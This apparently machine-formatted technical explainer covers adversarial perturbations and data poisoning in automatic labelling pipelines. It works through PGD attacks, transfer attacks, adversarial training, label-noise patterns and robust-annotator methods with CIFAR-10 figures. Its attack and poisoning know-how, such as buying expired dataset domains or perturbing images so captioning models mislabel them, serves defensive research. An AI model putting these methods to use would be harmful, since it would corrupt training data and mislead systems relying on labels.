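# Automatic Labelling of Unlabelled Data That May Have Been Adversarially Perturbed

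## Automatic labelling and adversarial perturbations

Automatic labelling uses a trained model to label data that no person has labelled. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to a data item, usually an image, that causes a model to mislabel it even though a person sees no difference. If someone perturbs part of a dataset before a model labels it, wrong labels enter the dataset, and any model later trained on it learns from them.

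### From pool to student model

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason for letting a model do the labelling. Labelling by hand takes human work and becomes extremely expensive when only an expert such as a doctor can do it, while unlabelled data is cheap to collect. In some fields machine labels are already the norm. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators released between 2022 and 2024, ten of which came with some documentation of their training data. Nine of those ten used images from the internet. Every documented generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 trained on captions from a vision-language model, which takes in an image and produces text.

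Suppose a team has 11,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of thing (cats, ships, trucks and so on) but can label only 1,000 of them by hand. The remaining 10,000, which still need labels, are the pool. The team trains a model on the 1,000 labelled photographs. This model is the annotator, the term *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?* (2019) uses for a classifier that labels a whole unlabelled set in one go. For each photograph in the pool, the annotator computes a probability for each of the ten classes. The most probable class becomes the photograph's pseudo-label, a label that comes from a model and that later stages treat as true.

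Some pseudo-labels are little better than guesses, so most pipelines add a confidence filter. Sohn and colleagues keep a pseudo-label only if its probability reaches 0.95, so they would drop a photograph that scores 0.60 for "cat" and 0.35 for "dog". Other teams derive the threshold from data. In threshold-based auto-labelling, as *Pearls from Pebbles* (2024) describes it, people label a small batch, a model trains on that batch and labels every item on which its confidence clears a threshold, and the cycle repeats. Teams use a separate human-labelled validation set to choose a threshold that lets the model label as much of the pool as possible at a required accuracy. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, derive bounds on how much validation data is needed to guarantee that accuracy, and find that even a seemingly bad model can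 label a reasonable part of a pool accurately.

The last step is to train a student model on the hand labels and the surviving pseudo-labels. The annotator and the student can be the same network. In FixMatch, the network labels a lightly altered copy of each image (a flip or a small shift) and then trains to give the same label to a heavily distorted copy. With 250 hand labels and a large unlabelled set, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. We can therefore fairly assume that the annotator used by the team above labels 95% of unaltered photographs correctly.

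### How an attacker computes a perturbation

To a model, a photograph is a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and the usual way to measure it is by the largest change to any single value (the ℓ∞ distance). All the images within budget of an original x form the ε-ball around it:

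B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i }

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets the attacker move all 3,072 colour values in an image up or down by as much as eight levels each, about 3% of the scale. Papers that rescale colour values to run from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 0.031. Budgets have to be small because, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, an attacker who can shift every value by more than half the scale can turn any image a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover a label from that. At 8/255 a cat still looks like a cat, so "cat" is still the correct label.

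The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a model with parameters θ does badly on an item x whose right label is y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. The attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting x:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y) ) ]

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step α. The projection Π then moves any value that has left the ε-ball back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point in the ball and, with ε set to eight levels, take seven steps of two levels each. Without the projection, those steps could move a value 14 levels. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack,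 takes a single step of size ε. PGD needs the right label y, which the attacker can find here by looking at the photograph.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will find perturbations in the same ball with much higher loss, though they concede that isolated ones may exist.

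A high loss is also only a proxy for wrong labels, so an attack on an annotator should be judged by the labels the annotator produces. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) reports perturbations that drove a vision-language model's loss for a false target caption almost to zero when the experimenters supplied the caption's preceding words at each step. The model could still produce the original, correct description when it generated text without those words.

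### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train the model on perturbed examples. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the perturbation δ that maximises the current model's loss on each example. The outer minimum is training, which looks for parameters that keep the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of labelled images, runs PGD on each against the current model, and makes an ordinary training update on the perturbed images with their original labels. The next batch needs new perturbations because the update has changed the model.

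On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' conventionally trained network labelled 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack that could change each pixel value by at most eight levels. Such an attack can reduce an undefended model's accuracy to zero, so adversarial training is a large improvement, but the network still mislabels more than half of the perturbed images.

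### Label noise

Adversarial training assumes that the label y is correct. If a hand label is wrong, the model is trained to give that wrong answer throughout the perturbation ball. Researchers call such mistakes label noise and usually simulate them by flipping correct labels at random, using a table whose (i, j) entry is the probability that an item of class i is labelled j. *Co-teaching* (2018) sets out the two standard patterns. With c classes and a noise rate η, an item in either pattern keeps its correct label with probability 1 − η.

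- Symmetric flipping spreads the errors evenly, so each wrong class receives η/(c − 1).
- Pair flipping sends all the errors to one neighbouring class, which receives the full η.

With ten classes and a noise rate of η = 0.4, symmetric flipping leaves 60% of cats labelled "cat" and puts about 4.4% in each of the nine wrong classes. Pair flipping leaves the same 60% and labels the other 40% "dog". Pair flipping is much harder to learn from, as *SIGUA* (2018) notes, because the correct label is ahead of the next most common one by a far smaller margin. According to *Self-paced Resistance Learning against Overfitting on Noisy Labels* (2021), the correct label remains the most common if η < (c − 1)/c for symmetric flipping with c classes, which is 0.9 for ten classes, and if η < 0.5 for pair flipping.

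In both patterns, the chance of error depends only on the class, which describes careless labelling reasonably well. An attacker often chooses a particular wrong label, so errors caused by attacks look more like pair flipping than symmetric flipping. But an attacker also picks individual items, so neither pattern captures these errors fully.

### The labelling problem stated formally

A labeller has a set S of hand-labelled items, some of whose labels may be wrong, and a pool U of m unlabelled items. Before the labeller receives U, an attacker chooses a share r of its items, called the corruption ratio, and replaces each chosen item u with a perturbed version u′ inside the ball B(u, ε). The labeller does not know which items the attacker changed and never sees their originals. The labeller must use S and the altered pool to label every item, and the correct label for u′ is still that of u.

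Annotation accuracy is the share of the pool that gets the right label. It splits into accuracy on clean items, C, and accuracy on perturbed items, P:

A = (1 − r) × C + r × P

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| S | hand-labelled set | 1,000 photographs |
| U | pool | 10,000 photographs |
| ε | perturbation budget | 8/255 |
| r | corruption ratio | 0.2 (2,000 photographs) |
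| C | accuracy on clean items | 95% |
| P | accuracy on perturbed items | 0% |
| A | accuracy on the whole pool | 76% |

P can be zero in practice. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tested a model trained on pseudo-labels with no defence. It scored 96.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% under the strongest attack at 8/255. With such an annotator, the team gets 2,400 wrong labels, 400 of which are ordinary mistakes.

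The team can detect the attack by having people check a random 500 photographs from the pool. About 100 of them will be perturbed, and the measured accuracy will fall far short of 95%. A check on an older, clean validation set will show 95% accuracy and miss the attack. But even a random check is unlikely to detect the attack when r is small. If the pool contains ten perturbed photographs, a sample of 500 will contain 0.5 of them on average.

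Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels*, study this problem directly, with noisy hand labels and a pool in which the perturbed share ranges from none to all. Most research that combines unlabelled data with adversarial robustness addresses a different problem. Carmon and colleagues use 500,000 unperturbed, unlabelled images to train a student that will withstand later attacks (robust self-training). They say they train their annotator in the ordinary way, without a defence, because it only needs to label non-adversarial data well. A good result is therefore evidence that the student resists attacks, but not that the annotator could have labelled a perturbed pool.

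### What the attacker wants

An attacker's only goal may be to have the perturbed item labelled wrongly, either with any wrong label or with a chosen one. For example, a seller may want a forbidden product listed under a harmless category. P directly measures such mislabelling.

The attacker may instead want to change the labels of unperturbed items. This can work when the annotator learns from the pool as well as from S, as FixMatch does. A pool prepared for this purpose is called a poisoned pool. The damage shows up in C, so a low P is not the only sign of a successful attack.

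The attacker may instead target the student model. Wu and colleagues demonstrate the full attack on image generators. An attacker who posts pictures of statues with the caption "cat" achieves little, because the vision-language model will replace the caption with a correct one. So the attacker perturbs the pictures until the vision-language model labels them as cats. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, this succeeded on 71% to 93% of images, depending on the dataset and which of three captioning models labelled them. Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 image-caption pairs, including 125 mislabelled images for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for one of those concepts, the generator failed to produce it 88% to 98% of the time, compared with about 9% for a clean model. The mislabelled images made up a quarter of the fine-tuning set, which is a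 large share, but as few as 25 pushed the failure rate above 60%.

The distribution of labelling errors can affect the student more than their number. Suppose that a pool of 10,000 examples includes 1,000 cats, and the attacker gets 600 of them labelled "dog". Only 6% of the pool's labels have changed, so overall annotation accuracy barely falls, but most of the cats now carry the same wrong label.

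NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion, which alters a trained model's inputs, from poisoning, which alters a model's training data. A perturbed pool can be both an evasion attack on the annotator and a poisoning attack on the student.

### What the attacker knows

Getting items into a pool can be cheap. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) looked for images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned web images, whose internet domains were for sale. A buyer could have controlled enough of them for an attack for $1,000 in total. The researchers swapped the images only in their own copy. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, changed the trained model's classification of a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

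Attackers' knowledge of the annotator varies more. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box when the attacker knows almost nothing and can at most send queries. Grey-box attacks fall between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. PGD as written above is a white-box attack because it needs the model's gradients. An attacker without them can train a substitute model and compute perturbations on that, but these transfer only partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD computed on the network itself and 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on an independently trained copy.

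White-box access is a plausible assumption. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, every documented generator since DALL-E 3, except those from OpenAI and Google, used a publicly available captioning model. Access to only part of the system may be enough. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) assumes access only to the vision encoder, the component that turns an image into numbers for the language model, and notes that perturbations made against a public encoder can be used against any system built on it.

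The attacker may also know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the agreed threat model. The paper suggests running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If one attack fools an annotator on 1,200 of the team's 2,000 perturbed photographs and another fools it on 700 of the remaining 800, then P is 5%, whereas the first attack alone would give 40%.

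Adaptive evaluation, which tests a defence against attacks designed for it, is hard to do well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all of which had come with an attempt at adaptive evaluation. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated and must be tuned to each defence. A robustness figure for an annotator is therefore an upper bound that a more careful attack could lower.

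## Why a standard annotator mislabels perturbed data

A standard annotator's decision boundary between "cat" and "dog" is the set of images for which those two classes tie for the highest score. To get a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", an attacker has to move it across that boundary. The budget allows only a small change to each colour value, but the attacker can choose whether to raise or lower each one so that the effects add up.

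### How tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear annotator with two classes. It multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

A positive score s means "cat" and a negative score means "dog", so the boundary is at s = 0. The logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability of "cat". Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1 and the weights, some positive and some negative, have an average size of 0.1. Suppose also that a photograph of a cat scores +4, which gives a 98.2% probability of "cat".

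The attacker lowers every colour value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. On average, each change lowers the score by 0.031 × 0.1, or about 0.003, which is negligible. But there are 3,072 of them, and they all push the same way. With m for the average size of a weight and n for the number of values, the total drop is

ε × m × n = 8/255 × 0.1 × 3,072 ≈ 9.6

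The score falls from +4 to −5.6, and the annotator now gives "dog" a probability of 99.6%. A budget of four levels out of 255 would already have lowered the score by 4.8 and changed the label. (Values already at the end of the scale can't move further, so the real drop would be a little smaller.)

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because most of its effects cancel. If each value moves eight levels up or down at random, the typical shift is ε × m × √n, or about 0.17, which is 55 times smaller than the attacker's. An annotator can therefore label grainy photographs very accurately and still fail on adversarially perturbed ones.

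Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white. Training with random noise helped little. A small neural network that classified all ten digits mislabelled 89.4% of perturbed images after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with random changes of the same size, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

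Deep networks aren't linear, and how well the linear explanation applies to them is disputed. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the same sum applies approximately. Many networks divide the space of images into regions and behave linearly within each one, so if the linear explanation were right, an image and its perturbed version would lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lay in different regions, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. So adding up thousands of small effects explains why a small budget can be enough, but a single sum doesn't describe the network's behaviour across the whole ε-ball. PGD doesn't rely on a single sum, because it recomputes the gradient after every small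 step.

### Perturbations made on another model

An attacker without access to the annotator can still use a substitute model to perturb the annotator's pool. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) calls the substitute the surrogate and the attacked model the target, which here is the annotator. The attacker sends the target no queries while making the perturbations. A perturbation that fools the surrogate transfers if the target also mislabels the item.

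Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured how often an attack on one network transfers to another. He trained a ResNet18, a common 18-layer image-recognition network, and used ten steps of PGD at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, to push images towards a chosen wrong class. The attack succeeded on 99.6% of attempts. A second ResNet18, trained from a fresh random start, assigned the chosen class to 52.1% of the same images.

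If the team's annotator behaved like the second network, it would give about 1,040 of the 2,000 perturbed photographs the label the attacker wanted. Its accuracy would be at most 48% on the perturbed photographs and at most 86% on the whole pool. A direct attack that always succeeds would lower accuracy on the whole pool to 76%. However, Nakkiran's two networks shared a design and a training set, which makes transfer easier.

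*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested every ordered pair among 60 detectors of faked images, 3,540 pairs for each attack. Transfer increased when the two detectors shared a backbone (the main body of the network) or training data, and the more important factor varied by attack. An attack could have a low success rate from one surrogate, or a low average over many, and still work well from another. Keeping the annotator's design secret is therefore weak protection, because the attacker may happen to pick a similar model as the surrogate.

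Other results suggest that published transfer rates can be too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) tested attacks on four modern image classifiers, using 500 images that every model had labelled correctly. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, success on other models dropped substantially, even where success on the attacked model stayed high. The choice of surrogate could also inflate the transfer rate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and found no standard way of evaluating transfer attacks, so rates from different papers are hard to compare. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) also points out that no transfer attack is guaranteed to succeed. This matters less to someone attacking a pool than to someone who must get one particular image past a filter,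 because a pool attacker can plant thousands of items and still benefit if only half of them work.

Findings differ on whether perturbations made with a robust surrogate transfer better. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that robust classifiers produced more transferable perturbations than standard ones. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness, used models from across the ranking as surrogates for nine attacks, and found no consistent relation between a surrogate's robustness and its transfer rate. These findings can both be true because the second paper compared only models that already had a defence.

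Whether perturbations transfer between models may depend more on how the models learn than on their design. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that perturbations transferred well between three different network designs trained on labelled images. They transferred poorly between one of those networks and a network of the same design trained by self-supervision, which means learning from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches. A team could make transfer harder by building its annotator on a self-supervised network. This wouldn't stop an attacker who knows about it, because the self-supervised networks had almost no resistance to direct attacks.

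### Why a confidence threshold does not help

An annotator can mislabel a perturbed item with high confidence. In the linear example, the photograph reaches the boundary, where the annotator is undecided, after about three and a half of the eight levels. The rest of the budget raises the probability of "dog" to 99.6%, well above FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. PGD also continues past the boundary, lowering the probability of the right label until it runs out of steps.

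Goodfellow and colleagues measured this in 2014 on a CIFAR-10 network, using the one-step fast gradient sign method to change each colour value by at most a fifth of the colour values' standard deviation. The network mislabelled 87.15% of the images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Since no probability can exceed 100%, at least 32% of those wrong labels must have had a probability above 95%. The network is old, and the attack did not specifically aim for confident errors, but an attacker who knew about the filter would.

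The filter can even increase the share of perturbed photographs in the pool. It removes clean photographs that are hard to classify, such as a cat seen from behind, and keeps perturbed ones that the annotator labels confidently. If it keeps 80% of the clean photographs and 95% of the perturbed ones, the perturbed share rises from 20% to 23%. Choosing the threshold on a clean validation set doesn't solve this, because on clean photographs confident labels are more accurate than unconfident ones.

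Filtering out low-confidence labels should catch more of a robust annotator's mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network had an average confidence of 81.4% on the perturbed images it mislabelled, compared with 97.6% for the same kind of network without adversarial training.

### What the student learns from the wrong labels

Randomly wrong labels are hard to learn because they don't match any pattern in the images. Zhu and colleagues flipped 20% or 40% of CIFAR-10 labels at random and trained a network normally. For about 60 passes through the data, the network fitted the correct labels much better than the wrong ones. It then caught up on the wrong ones, which it had to memorise one by one.

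Wrong labels caused by an attack are different. The attacker has put something into the image that made one model say "dog", and another model may be able to learn it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within budget:

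useful: E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature helps a network classify unaltered images, but an attacker can reverse it. In ordinary training, networks learn any feature that helps them classify, so they learn both robust and non-robust features. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves, for a simplified kind of data, that networks mainly learn the non-robust feature in ordinary training and that adversarial training suppresses it.

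To show that non-robust features are real patterns in the data, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They trained a standard network, a ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moved every class to the next one, so that cats became "deer" and deer became "dog".
3. They ran 100 steps of PGD to push the image towards the target class. The budget was 0.5 in ℓ₂ distance (the square root of the summed squared changes), which comes to about 2.3 levels per colour value if spread evenly.
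4. They stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label.

If a fooled annotator labelled perturbed photographs, a student trained on them would get the same kind of photograph-label pair. Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these sets in the ordinary way and tested them on unaltered photographs. As a control, they built the sets again with an adversarially trained network in step 1.

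| Training set | Test images given their true class | Test images given the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | not reported |
| Random targets, standard network | 63.3% | not reported |
| Fixed targets, standard network | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Random targets, robust network | 25.2% | not reported |
| Fixed targets, robust network | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The third row is surprising because the network labelled 43.7% of clean test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Every picture of a cat in its training set carried the label "deer", so it had learned to recognise cats from pictures of birds that PGD had pushed towards "cat". *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) deleted all the cat pictures from a similar training set, and the network still recognised clean cats. But it tended to label clean frogs as trucks, because the pictures pushed towards "frog" were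 the deleted cats, and the remaining frog pictures all had the label "truck".

So a student can fit an attacker's wrong labels by learning a general rule instead of memorising them. This is a problem for methods that detect wrong labels by their high loss, since labels that follow a rule should soon have a low loss. But Ilyas and colleagues perturbed the whole training set, whereas in a pool where r is 0.2, most deer labels belong to real deer, and the perturbed cats mainly strengthen the student's reliance on the faint deer pattern. What the student learns also depends on the perturbation budget. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-target experiment at 8/255 in ℓ∞ distance, the student assigned 23.7% of test images to their true class and 40.4% to the next class, so it learned more from the visible animals than from the hidden patterns.

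### Objections and replies

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that PGD had added faint traces of ordinary, visible features. He trained a linear classifier on only ten features that he could prove were robust. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the random-target set, so visible features explain part of that result. On the fixed-target set it reached 6.81%, which is below chance. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about random targets but reply that they designed the fixed-target set to rule out this explanation, since its visible features point to the wrong class and a small perturbation can't reverse them. The 43.7% result on the fixed-target set therefore still holds and is the more reliable figure.

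Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbations. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on only those images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the true test labels. Wallace concludes that labels from a model leak information about that model, and that the perturbed pairs are one case of this. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the leaked information is the model's features, as they had originally claimed. Wallace's experiment means that even an automatic annotator's ordinary mistakes aren't random noise. If the annotator labels images with green backgrounds as frogs, a network trained on those labels will learn to do the same.

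Nakkiran showed that a student learns nothing useful from some perturbations. He changed PGD so that each step pushed one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. The resulting images fooled the first network 98.6% of the time and a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A student trained on these images with their fixed-target labels assigned 2.5% of clean images to their true class and 75.9% to the next class. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that finding perturbations that neither transfer nor teach strengthens the link between the two. An attacker could use either version of PGD. The ordinary version produces errors that transfer and that strengthen hidden patterns in the student. Nakkiran's version needs access to the annotator itself, but it teaches the student to label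 things that look like cats as deer, which is the same harm as pair flipping.

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features should count as features. They rebuilt CIFAR-10 images to contain only the features a standard classifier uses, then trained networks on them by one supervised and three self-supervised methods. They scored each method by its accuracy relative to training on the original images and used the lowest of the four scores. Non-robust features scored 0.307 and robust features 0.791. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work mainly for supervised learning. This narrows the finding of Ilyas and colleagues, but the danger to an unlabelled pool remains because most student models learn from labels.

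A newer explanation focuses on how the network represents features rather than on the data. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap, and an attacker can change one by slightly changing many unrelated ones. The paper claims only that this is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this explanation to the earlier one: adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to overlap. On a synthetic dataset with known non-robust features, the network dropped exactly those. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) notes that no single explanation covers all adversarial examples and that transfer is only partly understood.

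### When the label is right

Perturbed images can harm a student model even when their labels are correct. Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target result also works in reverse. Suppose an attacker pushes every training image towards the next class but the labels stay correct. The student sees the faint cat pattern only on pictures labelled "bird". By symmetry, it should mislabel clean images 43.7% of the time in the same way, calling cats birds and making the matching mistake for every other class. An annotator that resists the attack would give its student these image-label pairs. If only a fifth of the photographs in a pool are perturbed, clean cats labelled "cat" should cancel most of this effect, but a team that achieves perfect annotation accuracy may still want to remove perturbed items.

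Wrong labels in the hand-labelled set can also make the annotator easier to attack. Nakkiran built a toy dataset of all-black and all-white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them wrong labels. A simple linear rule can separate the two classes even after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, and a change of 0.01 was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

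## Training an annotator on adversarial examples when some of its own labels are wrong

Nakkiran's results on a toy dataset suggest that a network becomes easy to attack when it memorises wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial training helps, even though it spreads each wrong label over a whole ε-ball. An adversarially trained network is slow to learn wrong labels, and they used this to build a robust annotator that corrects some of the hand labels it is trained on during training.

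### The smoothing effect

Zhu and colleagues first show the effect on 23 points in a plane, each with one of two labels. They deliberately mislabelled two of the points. After ordinary training, a small network gave the wrong label in a pocket around each of these two points. They then trained the network adversarially, with a perturbation budget of 0.08 and PGD steps of 0.02. The pockets shrank as the attack took more steps and disappeared at four steps, which are exactly enough to move a point from the centre of its perturbation ball to the edge.

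Their explanation is that correct labels outnumber wrong ones. A cat image mislabelled "dog" usually lies near correctly labelled cats, and adversarial training trains the network to predict "cat" throughout the ball around each of them. The wrong label applies only to the ball around the mislabelled image, so the network learns to predict "cat" there too.

In a plane, neighbouring balls can overlap, so the majority can directly outweigh the exception. Photographs are much further apart. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) cites evidence that the classes in standard image datasets are separated, so in principle a large enough network could fit every ball, including the mislabelled ones. Limited capacity seems to prevent this. The networks in that paper could fit unaltered training images completely, but they still made errors on perturbed ones after 100 epochs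 (passes through the training data). However, *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows that deep networks can memorise perturbed images even when every label is random, although some adversarial training methods fail to converge on them.

Nobody can draw the pockets for CIFAR-10, so Zhu and colleagues looked for them indirectly. They sampled 100 random points in the ball around each mislabelled image and measured the entropy of the network's predictions, which is low when the network puts most of its probability on one label and high when it spreads it over several. Entropy fell quickly after epoch 60 under ordinary training but stayed high under adversarial training. By epoch 100, the ordinary network fitted the wrong labels about as well as the right ones, while the adversarially trained network still fitted the wrong ones much less well. This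 gap appeared in four sizes of ResNet. For a given noise rate, the adversarially trained network learned fewer of the wrong labels under pair flipping than under symmetric flipping.

Accuracy on new images followed the same pattern. With noisy labels, the ordinary network's accuracy rose and then fell as it memorised the labels, while the adversarially trained network's showed no obvious fall. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial training alone gave nearly the same accuracy as training on correct labels. On CIFAR-10 the wrong labels still did some damage, so there was reason to find and correct them.

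Smoothing can lower accuracy, because a network that doesn't fit exceptions also doesn't fit rare images with correct labels. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained a ResNet-50 against attacks of increasing ℓ₂ size. Between no attack and an attack size of 1.0, accuracy on unaltered training images fell from 99.98% to 86.03%, and accuracy on test images fell from 95.25% to 81.62%. The paper attributes part of this loss to the network's failure to memorise, and shows pairs of similar training and test images that an ordinary network classified correctly and the robust one got wrong.

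Wrong labels may also do more damage when nearby correct labels can't offset them. *FrameShield* (2025), a method for spotting abnormal events in video, trains on labels that each apply to a whole video. The paper argues that if a video containing an abnormal event is labelled "normal", adversarial perturbation exaggerates the abnormal frames, training keeps selecting them, and the network may never converge. This argument concerns one kind of training, but the same problem may affect anyone who labels items in groups.

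### Counting the steps to a different label

If a network refuses to learn a wrong label, an attacker should need very little effort to move the image away from that label. The geometry value κ measures this effort as the smallest number of PGD steps that change the network's label for an item. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* introduced it, with a simple way to compute it. Start from the unaltered image x(0) with given label y, run PGD for T steps, and before each step check whether the network still gives the label y:

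κ(x, y) = the number of steps t from 0 to T − 1 at which the network labels x(t) as y

A κ of 0 means that the network disagrees with the given label before any attack, and a κ of 3 means that its prediction changed after three steps. With T = 10, a κ of 10 means that the prediction had not changed after nine steps, but it may or may not have changed on the tenth.

The paper treats κ times the step size as an approximate distance from the image to the decision boundary, which can hold only for small κ. On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues use steps of 0.007 within a ball of radius 0.031, so a colour value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge on the fifth step. After that, PGD can only search inside the ball, so a higher κ means a longer search but not necessarily a greater distance.

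κ was introduced to weight training images, on the assumption that all labels were correct. Images with a low κ got more weight because images near the boundary help most in locating it. One of the weighting formulas, in its simplest setting, gives an image nearly full weight at κ = 0, half weight at κ = 5 and almost none at κ = 10. On a dataset with wrong labels, this would put the greatest weight on the mislabelled images. Zhu and colleagues instead treat a low κ as a sign that the label may be wrong.

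A high loss is the usual sign of a wrong label, but κ can be a better one, and a small calculation suggests why. Suppose 40% of cats have a wrong label and the network has learned only how often each label occurs, so it gives every cat a 60% probability of "cat". The loss for a label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to that label.

| Noise pattern | Loss of a cat labelled "cat" | Loss of a cat with a wrong label |
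|---|---|---|
| Symmetric flipping, 40% | 0.51 | 3.11 |
| Pair flipping, 40% | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Under pair flipping, the two losses are so close that ordinary variation between photographs will obscure the difference. But κ depends only on which label the model ranks first, which is "cat" in both rows, so every cat labelled "dog" has a κ of 0 and every cat labelled "cat" has a κ of at least 1.

Zhu and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs. With 20% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, many right and wrong labels had the same loss, and κ separated them better. With 40% pair flipping, the losses overlapped too much to be of much use, but κ still separated right and wrong labels well. They show this with density plots and don't report how many images each measure would misjudge. Some correctly labelled images also had a low κ, and these tended to be unusual, such as a deer against a confusing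 background, while those with a κ of 10 were typical and easy to recognise.

### How reliable is κ?

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, object that κ depends on the path the attack happens to take. On one image, ordinary PGD made almost no progress after 14 steps and had not changed the label after 50, so κ was 50 and the image looked very safe. A version of PGD with momentum and a better choice of step size changed the label at the 15th step. They also found easily attacked images among those with the maximum κ of 10. Their alternative is the probabilistic margin, which needs no attack in its simplest form:

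margin = probability of the given label − highest probability of any other label

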